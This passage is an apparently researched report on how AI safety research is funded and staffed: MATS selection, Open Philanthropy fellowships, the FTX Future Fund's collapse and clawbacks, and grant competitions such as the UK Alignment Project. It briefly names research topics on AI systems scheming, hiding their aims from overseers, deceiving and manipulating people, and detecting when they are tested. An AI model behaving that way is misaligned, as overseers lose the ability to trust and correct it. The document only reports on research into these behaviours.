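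MATS had 461 applicants in the summer of 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, and about 2,200 in the summer of 2026, which is less than a fivefold rise. Transformer reports a roughly twentyfold rise over three years, but to reach 2,200 that would have to start from about 110 applicants. MATS accepted a third of applicants in 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and made offers to about 5% in the summer of 2026.

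*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data, describes how that summer's selection worked. A language model first screened out applicants who fell below a minimum standard and then graded the rest. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which belongs to the same analysis, gives the formula for applicants who wanted to do experimental research:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

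Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the research they applied for, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it is in a distant one. Someone with 8 out of 10 for every skill would therefore score 8 overall with directly relevant experience, but 6.4 with experience in a distant area. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes might overlook, and it accepts applicants with no background in machine learning, but the formula makes it harder for them to get through.

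The 600 or so applicants with the highest scores then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 received offers. It is unclear how well this process picks the best researchers. In three earlier cohorts, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who was admitted, but not how highly mentors later rated them. Since mentors rated only the people they had admitted, the test might look more useful if rejected applicants had also taken part in the programme.

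### Mentors and topics

What a fellow studies depends most on the choice of mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares this part of the application to applying to doctoral supervisors. Applicants first choose broad areas, such as theory or policy, and then "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda.

Fellows' freedom to choose their projects varies widely between these streams. In one on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it, the mentors set the general direction of every project. A cybersecurity mentor assigns the direction but lets fellows decide how to pursue it. At the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, mentor and fellow agree on a project that suits both the centre's goals and the fellow's preferences. One biosecurity mentor will consider almost any related idea but must approve the final choice.

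In the MATS stream run by Anthropic employees, mentors pitch projects to fellows, who can also pitch their own. Fellows try projects out for about a week and then submit their preferences. The mentor who pitched a project becomes its main decision-maker. Fellows from this stream often go on to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, so a company can influence both what newcomers study and where they later work. University researchers also mentor fellows, but MATS is not part of UC Berkeley and does not give fellows student cards.

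MATS chooses its mentors, and for winter 2026 it accepted only about 27% of mentor applicants. Coefficient Giving, its main donor, therefore has a mostly indirect influence on research topics. But the donor also has its own stream, where fellows work as junior grantmakers, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. They can help decide what research the donor funds next by helping to investigate grants, pitching neglected projects to possible grantees and drafting parts of future calls for proposals.

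### Fellowships for doctoral students

Open Philanthropy also supported students who stayed in ordinary university departments. Its AI Fellowship, which began in 2018, covered a doctoral student's tuition and fees and paid a stipend of $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs. Support could last up to five years. The first class had seven students, and about 40 received fellowships over five classes.

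Open Philanthropy chose fellows for academic excellence and an interest in the long-term, large-scale effects of AI, but they kept their supervisors and worked on a wide range of subjects. Noam Brown, in the first class, built poker-playing systems at Carnegie Mellon. Lydia Liu studied fairness in machine learning at Berkeley, a subject closer to AI ethics than to alignment. Others became prominent in AI safety, such as Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Ethan Perez, who later did safety research at Anthropic. The fellowship appears to have ended with the class of 2022.

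Its fellows had less reason than those at MATS to choose a topic the donor favoured. They were already in a department, had several years of funding and answered to a professor who might have no connection to effective altruism. A MATS fellow has three months to produce something good enough to win an extension.

MATS plans a longer programme, the Residency, that could serve as an alternative to a doctorate. It is due to start in early 2027, and MATS says applicants will not need a doctorate, many publications or a background in AI safety. Residents will get more time to develop their own ideas, but may not get the degree they would need for a university post.

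### Where alumni work

In August 2026 MATS said that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. In May it had reported 80% for those who finished before 2025. The August figure includes more recent fellows, who have had less time to find jobs, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that alumni are leaving the field. Neither figure shows how many work at universities.

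MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. According to the unsigned analysis, people with successful careers were more likely to answer. Across the cohorts included in its breakdown by employer, about 95% of respondents count as working at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a leading AI company. These categories must overlap heavily, which makes the breakdown hard to interpret. Thirty-two respondents said they had gained better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

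An earlier survey covered cohorts up to the summer of 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, 72 people responded, 46% of those asked, and 68% of respondents had published alignment research. MATS reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and people who enjoyed a fellowship may overestimate how much it helped them.

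A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The summer 2026 round left about 63 people on the waiting list, and many of them were probably almost as strong as those who got in. If MATS followed both groups for a few years, it could learn whether the fellowship changes careers or whether most fellows would have succeeded anyway.

### Recruitment or choice

Critics argue that this path leads students to adopt a ready-made view of AI. Transformer notes that a "tight circle" of donors close to effective altruism funds much of the training, and warns that a small community may mistake groupthink for truth. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues raised related concerns in a study of the field's culture. In 2023 MATS said there was a real concern that training programmes might bring in too many people with "naive or overly deferent viewpoints".

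Some of the criticism comes from people who want more such programmes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, guneyulasturker, who was planning an organisation to build the field of AI welfare, asked what AI safety had got wrong and suggested its training had become "over-optimized for researchers". One commenter replied that the field treats possible dangers as inevitable because it assumes any capable AI will behave like an animal with a drive to survive. Students who learn this assumption in their first course may never seriously consider other ways to design AI.

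The main reply is that most fellows have already chosen the subject. Kidd's early description of an ideal applicant included a strong wish to work on alignment, particularly to reduce catastrophic risk. He has also said that MATS focuses more on speeding up researchers' progress than on converting people. He argues that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. On this account, any persuasion happens mostly before MATS, in the clubs, courses and summer camps.

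The selection data partly support him. References from people at AI safety organisations were the kind most strongly associated with selection, which favours applicants already known in the field. But MATS no longer requires prior experience in AI safety, and some people in the field now complain that too many fellows are interested in machine learning but care too little about the danger of extinction. MATS's leaders accept that many mentors mainly want people who are good at research, and see this as an advantage. That priority makes the programme poorly suited to indoctrination, though fellows may still pick up their mentors' assumptions.

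Students can also leave a club easily, as Lin did. Questioning the field's assumptions becomes harder later, when a fellow's income, housing and next reference all depend on people who share them. No survey covers the students who dropped out, so nobody knows how many left because they disagreed.

The argument that universities offered no alternative was stronger when MATS began, because few professors would supervise alignment research then. Naomi Saphra of Harvard now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' demand for advisers had led some language researchers to take up interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

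## The FTX Future Fund and its collapse in 2022

The FTX Future Fund gave grants for work on AI, pandemics and other subjects that it thought would shape humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and stopped that November, when FTX went bankrupt. It promised the Atlas Fellowship $5 million for its scholarships and summer camp, and awarded grants for AI research to academics at Cornell, Berkeley and Cambridge.

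### A second large donor

At 20, Bankman-Fried decided to "earn to give", that is, to make as much money as he could and give it away, according to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). Three of his colleagues also contributed. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in its first year and said it could manage up to $1 billion. Its priorities included safe AI, preventing biological catastrophes, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism itself.

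The FTX Future Fund gave researchers a second very large donor to apply to, but its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had learned grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, where he investigated its largest grants to the Oxford and Berkeley centres. William MacAskill was on his small team. The fund thanked Open Philanthropy's staff for their help and copied its 10% limit on universities' overhead.

By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, FTX Future Fund (2022) reported. It chose them in three ways:

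| Who chose | All grants | Total | AI grants | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

Some of the largest sums went to organisations within effective altruism. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, received $15 million, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, received $13.9 million. Fortune (2022) noted that the fund gave substantial amounts to groups with close ties to its board.

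The fund's commitments had reached $210 million by September, including $50 million from regrantors, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). Fortune gave a total of $160 million for the same date, probably because it left out the regrantors. Both figures are for money promised, and it is unclear how much the fund had paid when it stopped.

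### Regranting

A regrantor is someone who receives a budget from a donor and decides which grants to make with it. The FTX Future Fund invited 21 people at first, most with between $250,000 and a few million dollars to give away over about six months, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). By April it had more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000.

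Regrantors recommended promising projects to the fund. Staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how well they chose. They earned more if the fund itself later supported a project they had discovered.

The fund defended regranting by arguing that large donors don't always hear about the best opportunities, while people with other contacts might. Regranting was also fast, which helped applicants with small, urgent needs. One regrant, for example, gave $28,500 for a summer of alignment research in Berkeley. About two-thirds of the regrants were for less than $50,000, but these totaled only $2 million, compared with $23 million for the 11 largest.

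The fund did not publish the regrantors' names, a choice that readers of its June update debated on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some argued that a public list would expose regrantors to flattery and to proposals written to suit their tastes. But secrecy favours applicants who already know a regrantor. Jaan Tallinn's fund names its recommenders and has several of them review the same applications, whereas a Future Fund regrantor could choose alone. Nobody outside the Future Fund could tell which regrantor had chosen a grant.

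### The academics who won grants

At least 20 researchers at leading universities won grants of more than $100,000, and university-linked projects on all subjects won over $13 million in total, as Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, calculated from the fund's announcements. An archived copy of its grant lists from July 2022 includes at least seven grants for university researchers working on AI:

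| Researcher | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1,500,000 | Alignment theory |
| Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Learning human values in a way that carries over to new situations |
| Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | Whether language models could learn to deceive and manipulate people |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers | $380,000 | Statistical arguments about existential risk, and risks from AI |
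| Gabriel Recchia, Cambridge | $380,000 | Training language models to find flaws in other models' arguments |
| Daniel Brown, Utah | $280,000 | Checking whether an AI system's values match a person's |
| Claudia Shi, Columbia | $100,000 | Research assistants for a doctoral student in AI safety |
| Total | $4,040,000 | |

Häggström's money came from a regrantor. The other six grants almost certainly came from the open call, because the only AI grant that staff had made on their own initiative was far larger. If so, these six researchers won about $3.7 million of the roughly $5 million that the open call awarded for AI. Regrantors had given about twice as much to AI, but mostly to non-profits and individuals.

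The open call probably suited academics because they are used to writing applications and didn't need to know a regrantor. But over 1,700 people applied in three weeks, and only about 4% succeeded. Staff also thought their other work achieved more than twice as much per hour, and they had no plans to repeat the call in the next few months. The route that had worked best for universities had therefore closed, at least temporarily, before FTX failed.

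On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead, MacAskill and their three colleagues announced their resignations. *FTX Future Fund Disappoints Researchers from Top Universities* quotes them as having "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They also said the fund was unlikely to honour its promises. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him a year later.

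Korbinian Kettnaker lost his place at Cambridge because FTX collapsed before any of his $158,000 grant from the fund arrived. He had started a four-year doctorate in the philosophy of computer science in October 2022, relying on the grant. His fees and stipend came to about £45,000 a year, so it would have covered roughly three years. Howcroft reports that Kettnaker's college gave him until 31 January to find other money and that he left the next day.

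The largest of the seven grants was $1.5 million to Cornell for Lionel Levine, his students and his collaborators to work on alignment in the mathematics department. Cornell did not answer Howcroft's questions, so it is unclear how much of the money arrived, what it paid for, or whether the university returned any of it.

The FTX Future Fund recommended $100,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hires staff and buys equipment for university groups, to employ a second operations worker. The fund also recommended $155,000 for a competition that BERI would administer, in which AI systems learned from human feedback in the game Minecraft. BERI grew from one full-time core employee to two in 2023, and by early 2024 it was helping 37 university groups. In February 2024 BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX money after settlement talks, so other money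 must have paid for the extra staff.

### Clawback

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets form an estate, whose managers try to repay the company's creditors. Clawback is the estate's power to recover money the company paid out before it failed.

US law allows a bankrupt company's estate to reverse some payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. For FTX, that period began in mid-August 2022, after the fund had announced most of its university grants. But an estate can also recover "fraudulent transfers" from the previous two years. These include payments that an insolvent company made without getting fair value in return, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Gifts are clearly at risk, because the company gets nothing back. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, so all its payments fell within the two years.

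Suppose a university received $100,000 in April 2022 and had spent $60,000 of it on a doctoral student's salary by November. The estate could still demand the full $100,000, and the university would have to find the $60,000 elsewhere. A researcher who had received the money personally would be worse off, with no institution to share the cost.

In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused. Its lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. By the spring of 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal team. The lawyers had concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would cost more than it would recover, but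 some people with grants below $50,000 still received letters demanding repayment.

Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid back $26.8 million, Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates*. That was everything the charities had received from FTX in 2022, and probably more than a third of the $70 million.

Stanford University also agreed to return all of its FTX gifts, which FTX's lawyers put at about $5.5 million. Stanford said the gifts were largely for preventing and studying pandemics (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*). The Canadian universities Toronto, Ottawa and Western did not tell reporters that they planned to return their grants, according to The Logic's *FTX's charitable arm funded three Canadian scholars*. The ethicist Arthur Schafer argued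 that the money should go back to its rightful owners however good the research was.

In May 2024 the FTX estate sued two recipients of FTX money for about $5 million: the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley non-profit, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). Lightcone says it had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it on the agreed work before FTX collapsed. It also says it offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, and that the estate refused without making a counter-offer. The Center for Applied Rationality asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it "fatally flawed" (Lever, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*, 2024).

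The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to bring such claims. Molly White reported in her newsletter that it filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days in November 2024, around the deadline. Several were against non-profits and political committees. Most academics with small grants could then feel fairly safe, though one grantee warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that people with large grants outside the United States might still want to ask a local lawyer.

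### Who filled the gap

Open Philanthropy invited Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse to apply to it for funding. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, applied successfully. Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years for his research on how neural networks generalise, meaning how they perform on data not used to train them.

This help was for future work and did not extend to old debts. Open Philanthropy declined Lightcone's request for money to repay FTX's creditors. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone a grant in 2023, but Lightcone says the grant was barely enough to cover its existing liabilities.

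Open Philanthropy also had less to give at a time when it had to choose among the Future Fund's former grantees as well as its own. It wrote in a review of the period that its available assets fell by half and then recovered half of the loss, which left them at about three-quarters of their earlier value.

The Future Fund had committed about $20 million to AI in roughly four months. That rate, about $60 million a year, was more than a third of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2024. The fund's collapse removed a serious alternative to Open Philanthropy and left alignment researchers more dependent on it than if the fund had survived. They were probably about as dependent as in 2021, before the fund existed, but some now had unfinished projects and possible debts.

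It is unclear how much independence from Open Philanthropy the fund would have given researchers had it survived. Beckstead and his colleagues shared many of Open Philanthropy's priorities, so a researcher rejected by one funder for doubting the importance of existential risk might not have done better with the other. The fund's more than 100 regrantors could have made more difference, since each could support a project that the staff would have missed.

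### Checking the donor

Before the collapse, staff at three University of California campuses commented on the fund's launch announcement to ask for details such as its address, full legal name and charitable status. An administrator at Irvine wrote that the university could not confirm that the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent, was a US charity. Without proof, Irvine could apply only at its full federal overhead rate, which the fund would not pay.

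These questions were about paperwork, and good answers would not have revealed that FTX was misusing its customers' money. Professional investors also missed it when they put $400 million into FTX in early 2022, at a valuation of $32 billion. A university's gift office could hardly have been expected to do better, though it could have treated a new cryptocurrency fortune as a reason for caution.

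Stanford had a closer connection to FTX through Bankman-Fried's parents, Joseph Bankman and Barbara Fried, who both taught at its law school. FTX's lawyers alleged that Bankman chose who received some of the company's donations. The couple's lawyers called FTX's claims against them "completely false". Stanford's public statement covered returning the gifts but not how it would check future donors.

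Better checks on a donor's wealth would also not have solved Kettnaker's problem, which was that he started his course before the money arrived. A university can reduce that risk by asking a new donor to pay at least the first year in advance, or by agreeing to support the student if the donor fails. The university would still need its own money in reserve, because an advance payment could be clawed back.

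## Open grant competitions, from 2015 to the UK's Alignment Project

In an open grant competition, a funder publishes a call for the research it wants, and anyone eligible can send a proposal. The FTX Future Fund's open call and three other competitions have paid for university research on AI safety.

A donor can influence a competition by helping to write the call or by helping to pick the winners. A donor who leaves the choice of winners entirely to others may still have helped decide what the competition would fund.

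| | Future of Life Institute competition | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | The Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2015 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute, a charity | US National Science Foundation | UK AI Security Institute |
| Donors | Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy | The foundation itself, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 16 partners, including governments, AI companies and charities |
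| Total | About $7 million | $10.9 million announced | Over £27 million |
| Applications | Almost 300 | Unknown | Over 800 |
| Awards | 37 | 11 announced | 60 |
| Average award | About $190,000 | About $990,000 | About £450,000 |

### The 2015 competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, headed by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for such research. In the announcement, which Robohub reposted as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and added that he agreed with them. The institute set aside about $6 million for a first grant competition.

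The call was for projects to "maximize the future societal benefit of artificial intelligence while avoiding potential hazards". *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, encouraged members of the movement to apply. But the call was also open to computer scientists, lawyers, economists and ethicists, and its wording was broad enough to include people who had never thought about superintelligence. The first round required only 300 to 1,000 words, so it took little effort to try.

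Tegmark (2015) announced the 37 winning teams that July in *And the winners are…*, after what he called a "grueling expert review". One team, led by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, would study how AI systems could explain their decisions to people. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, also won a grant. Veloso and Dietterich have both served as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that they joined Tegmark on national radio to discuss the programme, so they were evidently willing to be publicly associated with AI safety.

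Other winners had worked on the subject for years. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Stuart Russell won the award that preceded his Berkeley centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports that the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge together received £1 million for policy and technical research. Anders Sandberg gives a figure of $1.8 million for the Oxford institute alone, which probably includes separate awards to its staff. Michael Webb of Stanford studied the economic effects of AI, and Heather Roff studied how people could keep meaningful control of AI-driven weapons.

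The competition probably attracted established scientists because they could build on their existing work. Veloso worked on robots, and a robot that can explain itself is useful whether or not AI threatens humanity. The open letter also helped, since it showed applicants that respected colleagues took the subject seriously. About a year and a half later, the Future of Life Institute credited the programme with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, though the workshop count includes some that grantees only attended. The grants also supported a 2016 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest meetings. Open Philanthropy thought this workshop had helped the field grow.

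The same freedom made it easy for researchers to relabel existing work as safety research. After reading the winners' reports, Open Philanthropy became more concerned that some proposals only nominally addressed AI safety and continued work that the researchers would have done anyway.

The grants were also small. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. The organisers had capped overhead at 15% and told finalists that proposals for under $100,000 were more likely to win. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the grants were hardly worth the long second-round application, and some strong teams from leading institutions did withdraw. The competition attracted eminent computer scientists, but the winners included relatively little work on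 deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that now underlies almost all leading AI systems. Open Philanthropy thought the withdrawals might partly explain this.

### A donor on the review panel

Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000, about 17% of the money. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates the grant to August 2015, a month after Tegmark announced the winners. But Open Philanthropy had raised the possibility near the end of the first round of review, and a major reason for considering a grant was that it would let its staff take part in the process.

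Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 first-round proposals that Open Philanthropy believes would otherwise have failed. Ten advanced, and four won grants. About eight of the 37 winners had ranked too low for a grant before Open Philanthropy added its money. If none of those eight was among Amodei's four, Open Philanthropy's involvement decided up to 12 of the 37 awards, or almost a third. The number may be lower, because the organisers could have reduced other grants to fund some of the eight anyway.

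Open Philanthropy's contribution also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which had to pay out $2 million in each of three years. If the panel had spent $500,000 of the first year's money on one-year projects, $500,000 would have gone unspent in each of the next two years, because those projects would have needed no more funding. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, and Howie Lempel, a programme officer there, helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects to fit Musk's terms.

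Open Philanthropy praised the panel for judging proposals on quality without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. However, Open Philanthropy had itself taken part in the process, and the Future of Life Institute's staff reviewed its assessment before publication. Daniel Dewey, who helped the institute run the competition, later joined Open Philanthropy to lead its work on AI.

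Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the institute had an incentive to present the proposals favourably, because it was asking Open Philanthropy for money while advising it on their quality. After reading the first-round proposals itself, Open Philanthropy thought significantly fewer were very strong than the institute's poll of reviewers had suggested. It also reported that some applicants were worried about who sat on the panel.

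### A private donor in a public programme

The open letter of 2015 seems to have influenced government funding too. An official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, contacted Russell partly because of it. Russell, who could offer NSF expertise but no money, then urged it to include language similar to the Future of Life Institute's in a funding call on AI systems that monitor themselves. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence on federal funding calls than it had thought.

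In 2023 Open Philanthropy helped fund a federal grant competition. The National Science Foundation's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), posted that February, carried the names and logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures alongside NSF's own. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for NSF to pass on to researchers. NSF then announced awards in *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*, and ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects. If all of the $5 million went to these 11 projects, Open Philanthropy paid for 46% of the $10.9 million.

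In a programme like this, the partners agree on a subject, NSF publishes the call, and researchers write proposals to fit it. Peer reviewers, rather than a grant investigator, then judge each proposal on NSF's two standard criteria: intellectual merit (how much the work could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (how it could benefit society). NSF makes the awards. One award notice, which GrantEngine reproduces, acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support and states that NSF evaluated the project using its own criteria.

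The donor's interests could still affect who won, because reviewers can choose only among proposals that fit the call. Under this call, systems had to be safe as well as accurate and efficient. According to the National Science Foundation, safety "requires ensuring that systems are robust to extreme events" and monitoring them for unusual and unsafe behaviour. Michael Littman of NSF told Federal News Network that software should remain safe even as it keeps adapting to new data. If one team proposed to study whether hiring software treats women unfairly, and another proposed to detect when a self-driving car meets conditions it has never seen, the second would fit the call much better. The first would probably lose even if every reviewer thought it was the better science.

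It is much harder to tell how far Open Philanthropy changed NSF's priorities. NSF had a programme on robust AI long before 2023, and engineers have always worried about extreme events. Open Philanthropy may have drawn NSF towards its own concerns, or may only have added money to a subject NSF already wanted to support. The call names the partners but doesn't show who proposed which wording.

The winning projects were closer to safety engineering than to the alignment research at Russell's centre. ExecutiveGov's examples include learning algorithms that take safety into account and methods for training systems to follow a formal specification. The project GrantEngine lists tests its methods on small self-driving racing cars. A researcher could do any of this work without a view on superintelligence, and many of the winners would probably have studied similar problems without the programme.

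The second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme. It isn't clear how many proposals NSF received in either round or how much it awarded after the second. Some of the work continues, including the racing-car project, which is due to run until July 2027.

### The Alignment Project and its partners

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the British government. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and by February 2026 the total had passed £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute lists itself and 15 other backers:

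- Public bodies and research organisations: the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), the Australian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency
- Companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic
- Charitable funders and investors: Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy

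Coefficient Giving, which under its old name helped pay for both of the other competitions, is not on the list. Some partners contribute things other than cash. Amazon offered £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), and some investors offered venture capital in exchange for shares in the companies they fund.

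The call focused on AI systems that act against people's intentions. Applicants could propose ways to prevent such systems from endangering "our collective security" even if they attempt it, or ways to design systems that don't attempt it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divided these problems into questions for separate disciplines, so that economists or cognitive scientists, for example, could find questions suited to their expertise. It also referred applicants to lists of ideas by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Anthropic was also a partner, so it could influence the topics of proposals through both its published agenda and its contribution.

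Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed five criteria for judging proposals: relevance, feasibility, innovation, the likelihood of a usable result, and the team's ability to deliver. Institute researchers known as research sponsors judged the short first-round proposals and shortlisted 101. They then spent several weeks helping those applicants revise their plans and budgets. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), research sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might argue for the applicants they had helped.

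This separation came after the most important cut, the shortlisting. About 7.5% of all applicants won a grant, compared with 59% of those shortlisted, so more than nine in ten rejections happened in the first stage. The institute's own researchers handled that stage, and the timetable allowed about a week for it. The sponsors could also suggest changes to a project before anyone decided on it, which neither the call's writers nor the panel could do. This advice could be very useful to an applicant new to alignment, but it might also make an unusual idea look more like the institute's existing work.

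The terms are stricter than those of a gift. The Alignment Project pays all eligible costs, including some overhead, but it normally pays monthly in arrears and only after researchers report on their milestones, so a university must spend its own money first. The risk of not being repaid is lower than it was with FTX, because a government department is much less likely to collapse. Researchers own what they invent, and the programme gets a free licence to use it. Publication rules depend on which partner pays, and the institute told applicants it would settle any restrictions case by case.

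### OpenAI's contribution

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, for the Alignment Project. That is 21% of the £27 million and enough for about 12 average-sized projects. OpenAI says its money does not influence selection and only lets the programme fund more proposals that have already passed review.

The dates support OpenAI's claim. The UK institute had planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI's announcement. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced its award on 10 February, more than a week before OpenAI's funding became public. The reviewers had probably finished most of their work before OpenAI joined, though OpenAI may have talked privately with the UK institute earlier.

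Under the programme's rules, however, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". At least one partner seems to have supported researchers from its own country. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reported that two projects by its researchers Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang were funded by the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR. OpenAI therefore seems to have given up a power that other partners could use, and applicants have only its word that it will do so again in any later round.

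OpenAI also had a link to the programme's advisory board before it gave any money. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, was on the advisory board from the start and is also on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. He was one of seven advisers, and most of the others were academics. They were to guide the programme's "direction and research focus". Another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. The institute had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that the advisers chose the winners.

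Because OpenAI joined late, it could also read the call and see what kind of research it attracted before deciding whether to contribute. This choice didn't depend on having any role in the competition. If OpenAI hadn't wanted the call's subject studied, it could have kept its money or given it elsewhere. Musk didn't have this option in 2015, because he made his gift before the call.

The UK government promised a second round in the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had told researchers in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

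### Who the open calls reached

The clearest evidence on whether open calls find people other funders miss is Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 competition. It judged that eight of the 37 grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism that were fairly likely to have done similar work anyway. Nine others seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition, and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It would probably not have funded another six, which dealt with policy and strategy. These were one donor's quick judgements, held with low confidence, but they suggest that the competition both found good projects the donor hadn't known about and funded some it would have turned down.

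The Alignment Project has also funded researchers well outside the groups that the donors' centre grants supported. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They study how rules and incentives affect behaviour, and will examine whether designers can influence an AI system by deciding what it remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. The Tübingen team, by contrast, will study a question that already interests many alignment researchers, whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

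The institute didn't say in its announcement how many of the 60 awards went to universities. University professors lead at least six of the projects. Bergemann and Morris lead one, Stanford professors, including those named in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, lead at least three, and Kong and Jiang, who teach at the University of Alberta, lead two. The true number is probably much higher, because not every winner's employer publishes a news story. Doctoral students could work on a project but could lead one only if the university employed them. The applicants came from 42 countries and the winners from eight.

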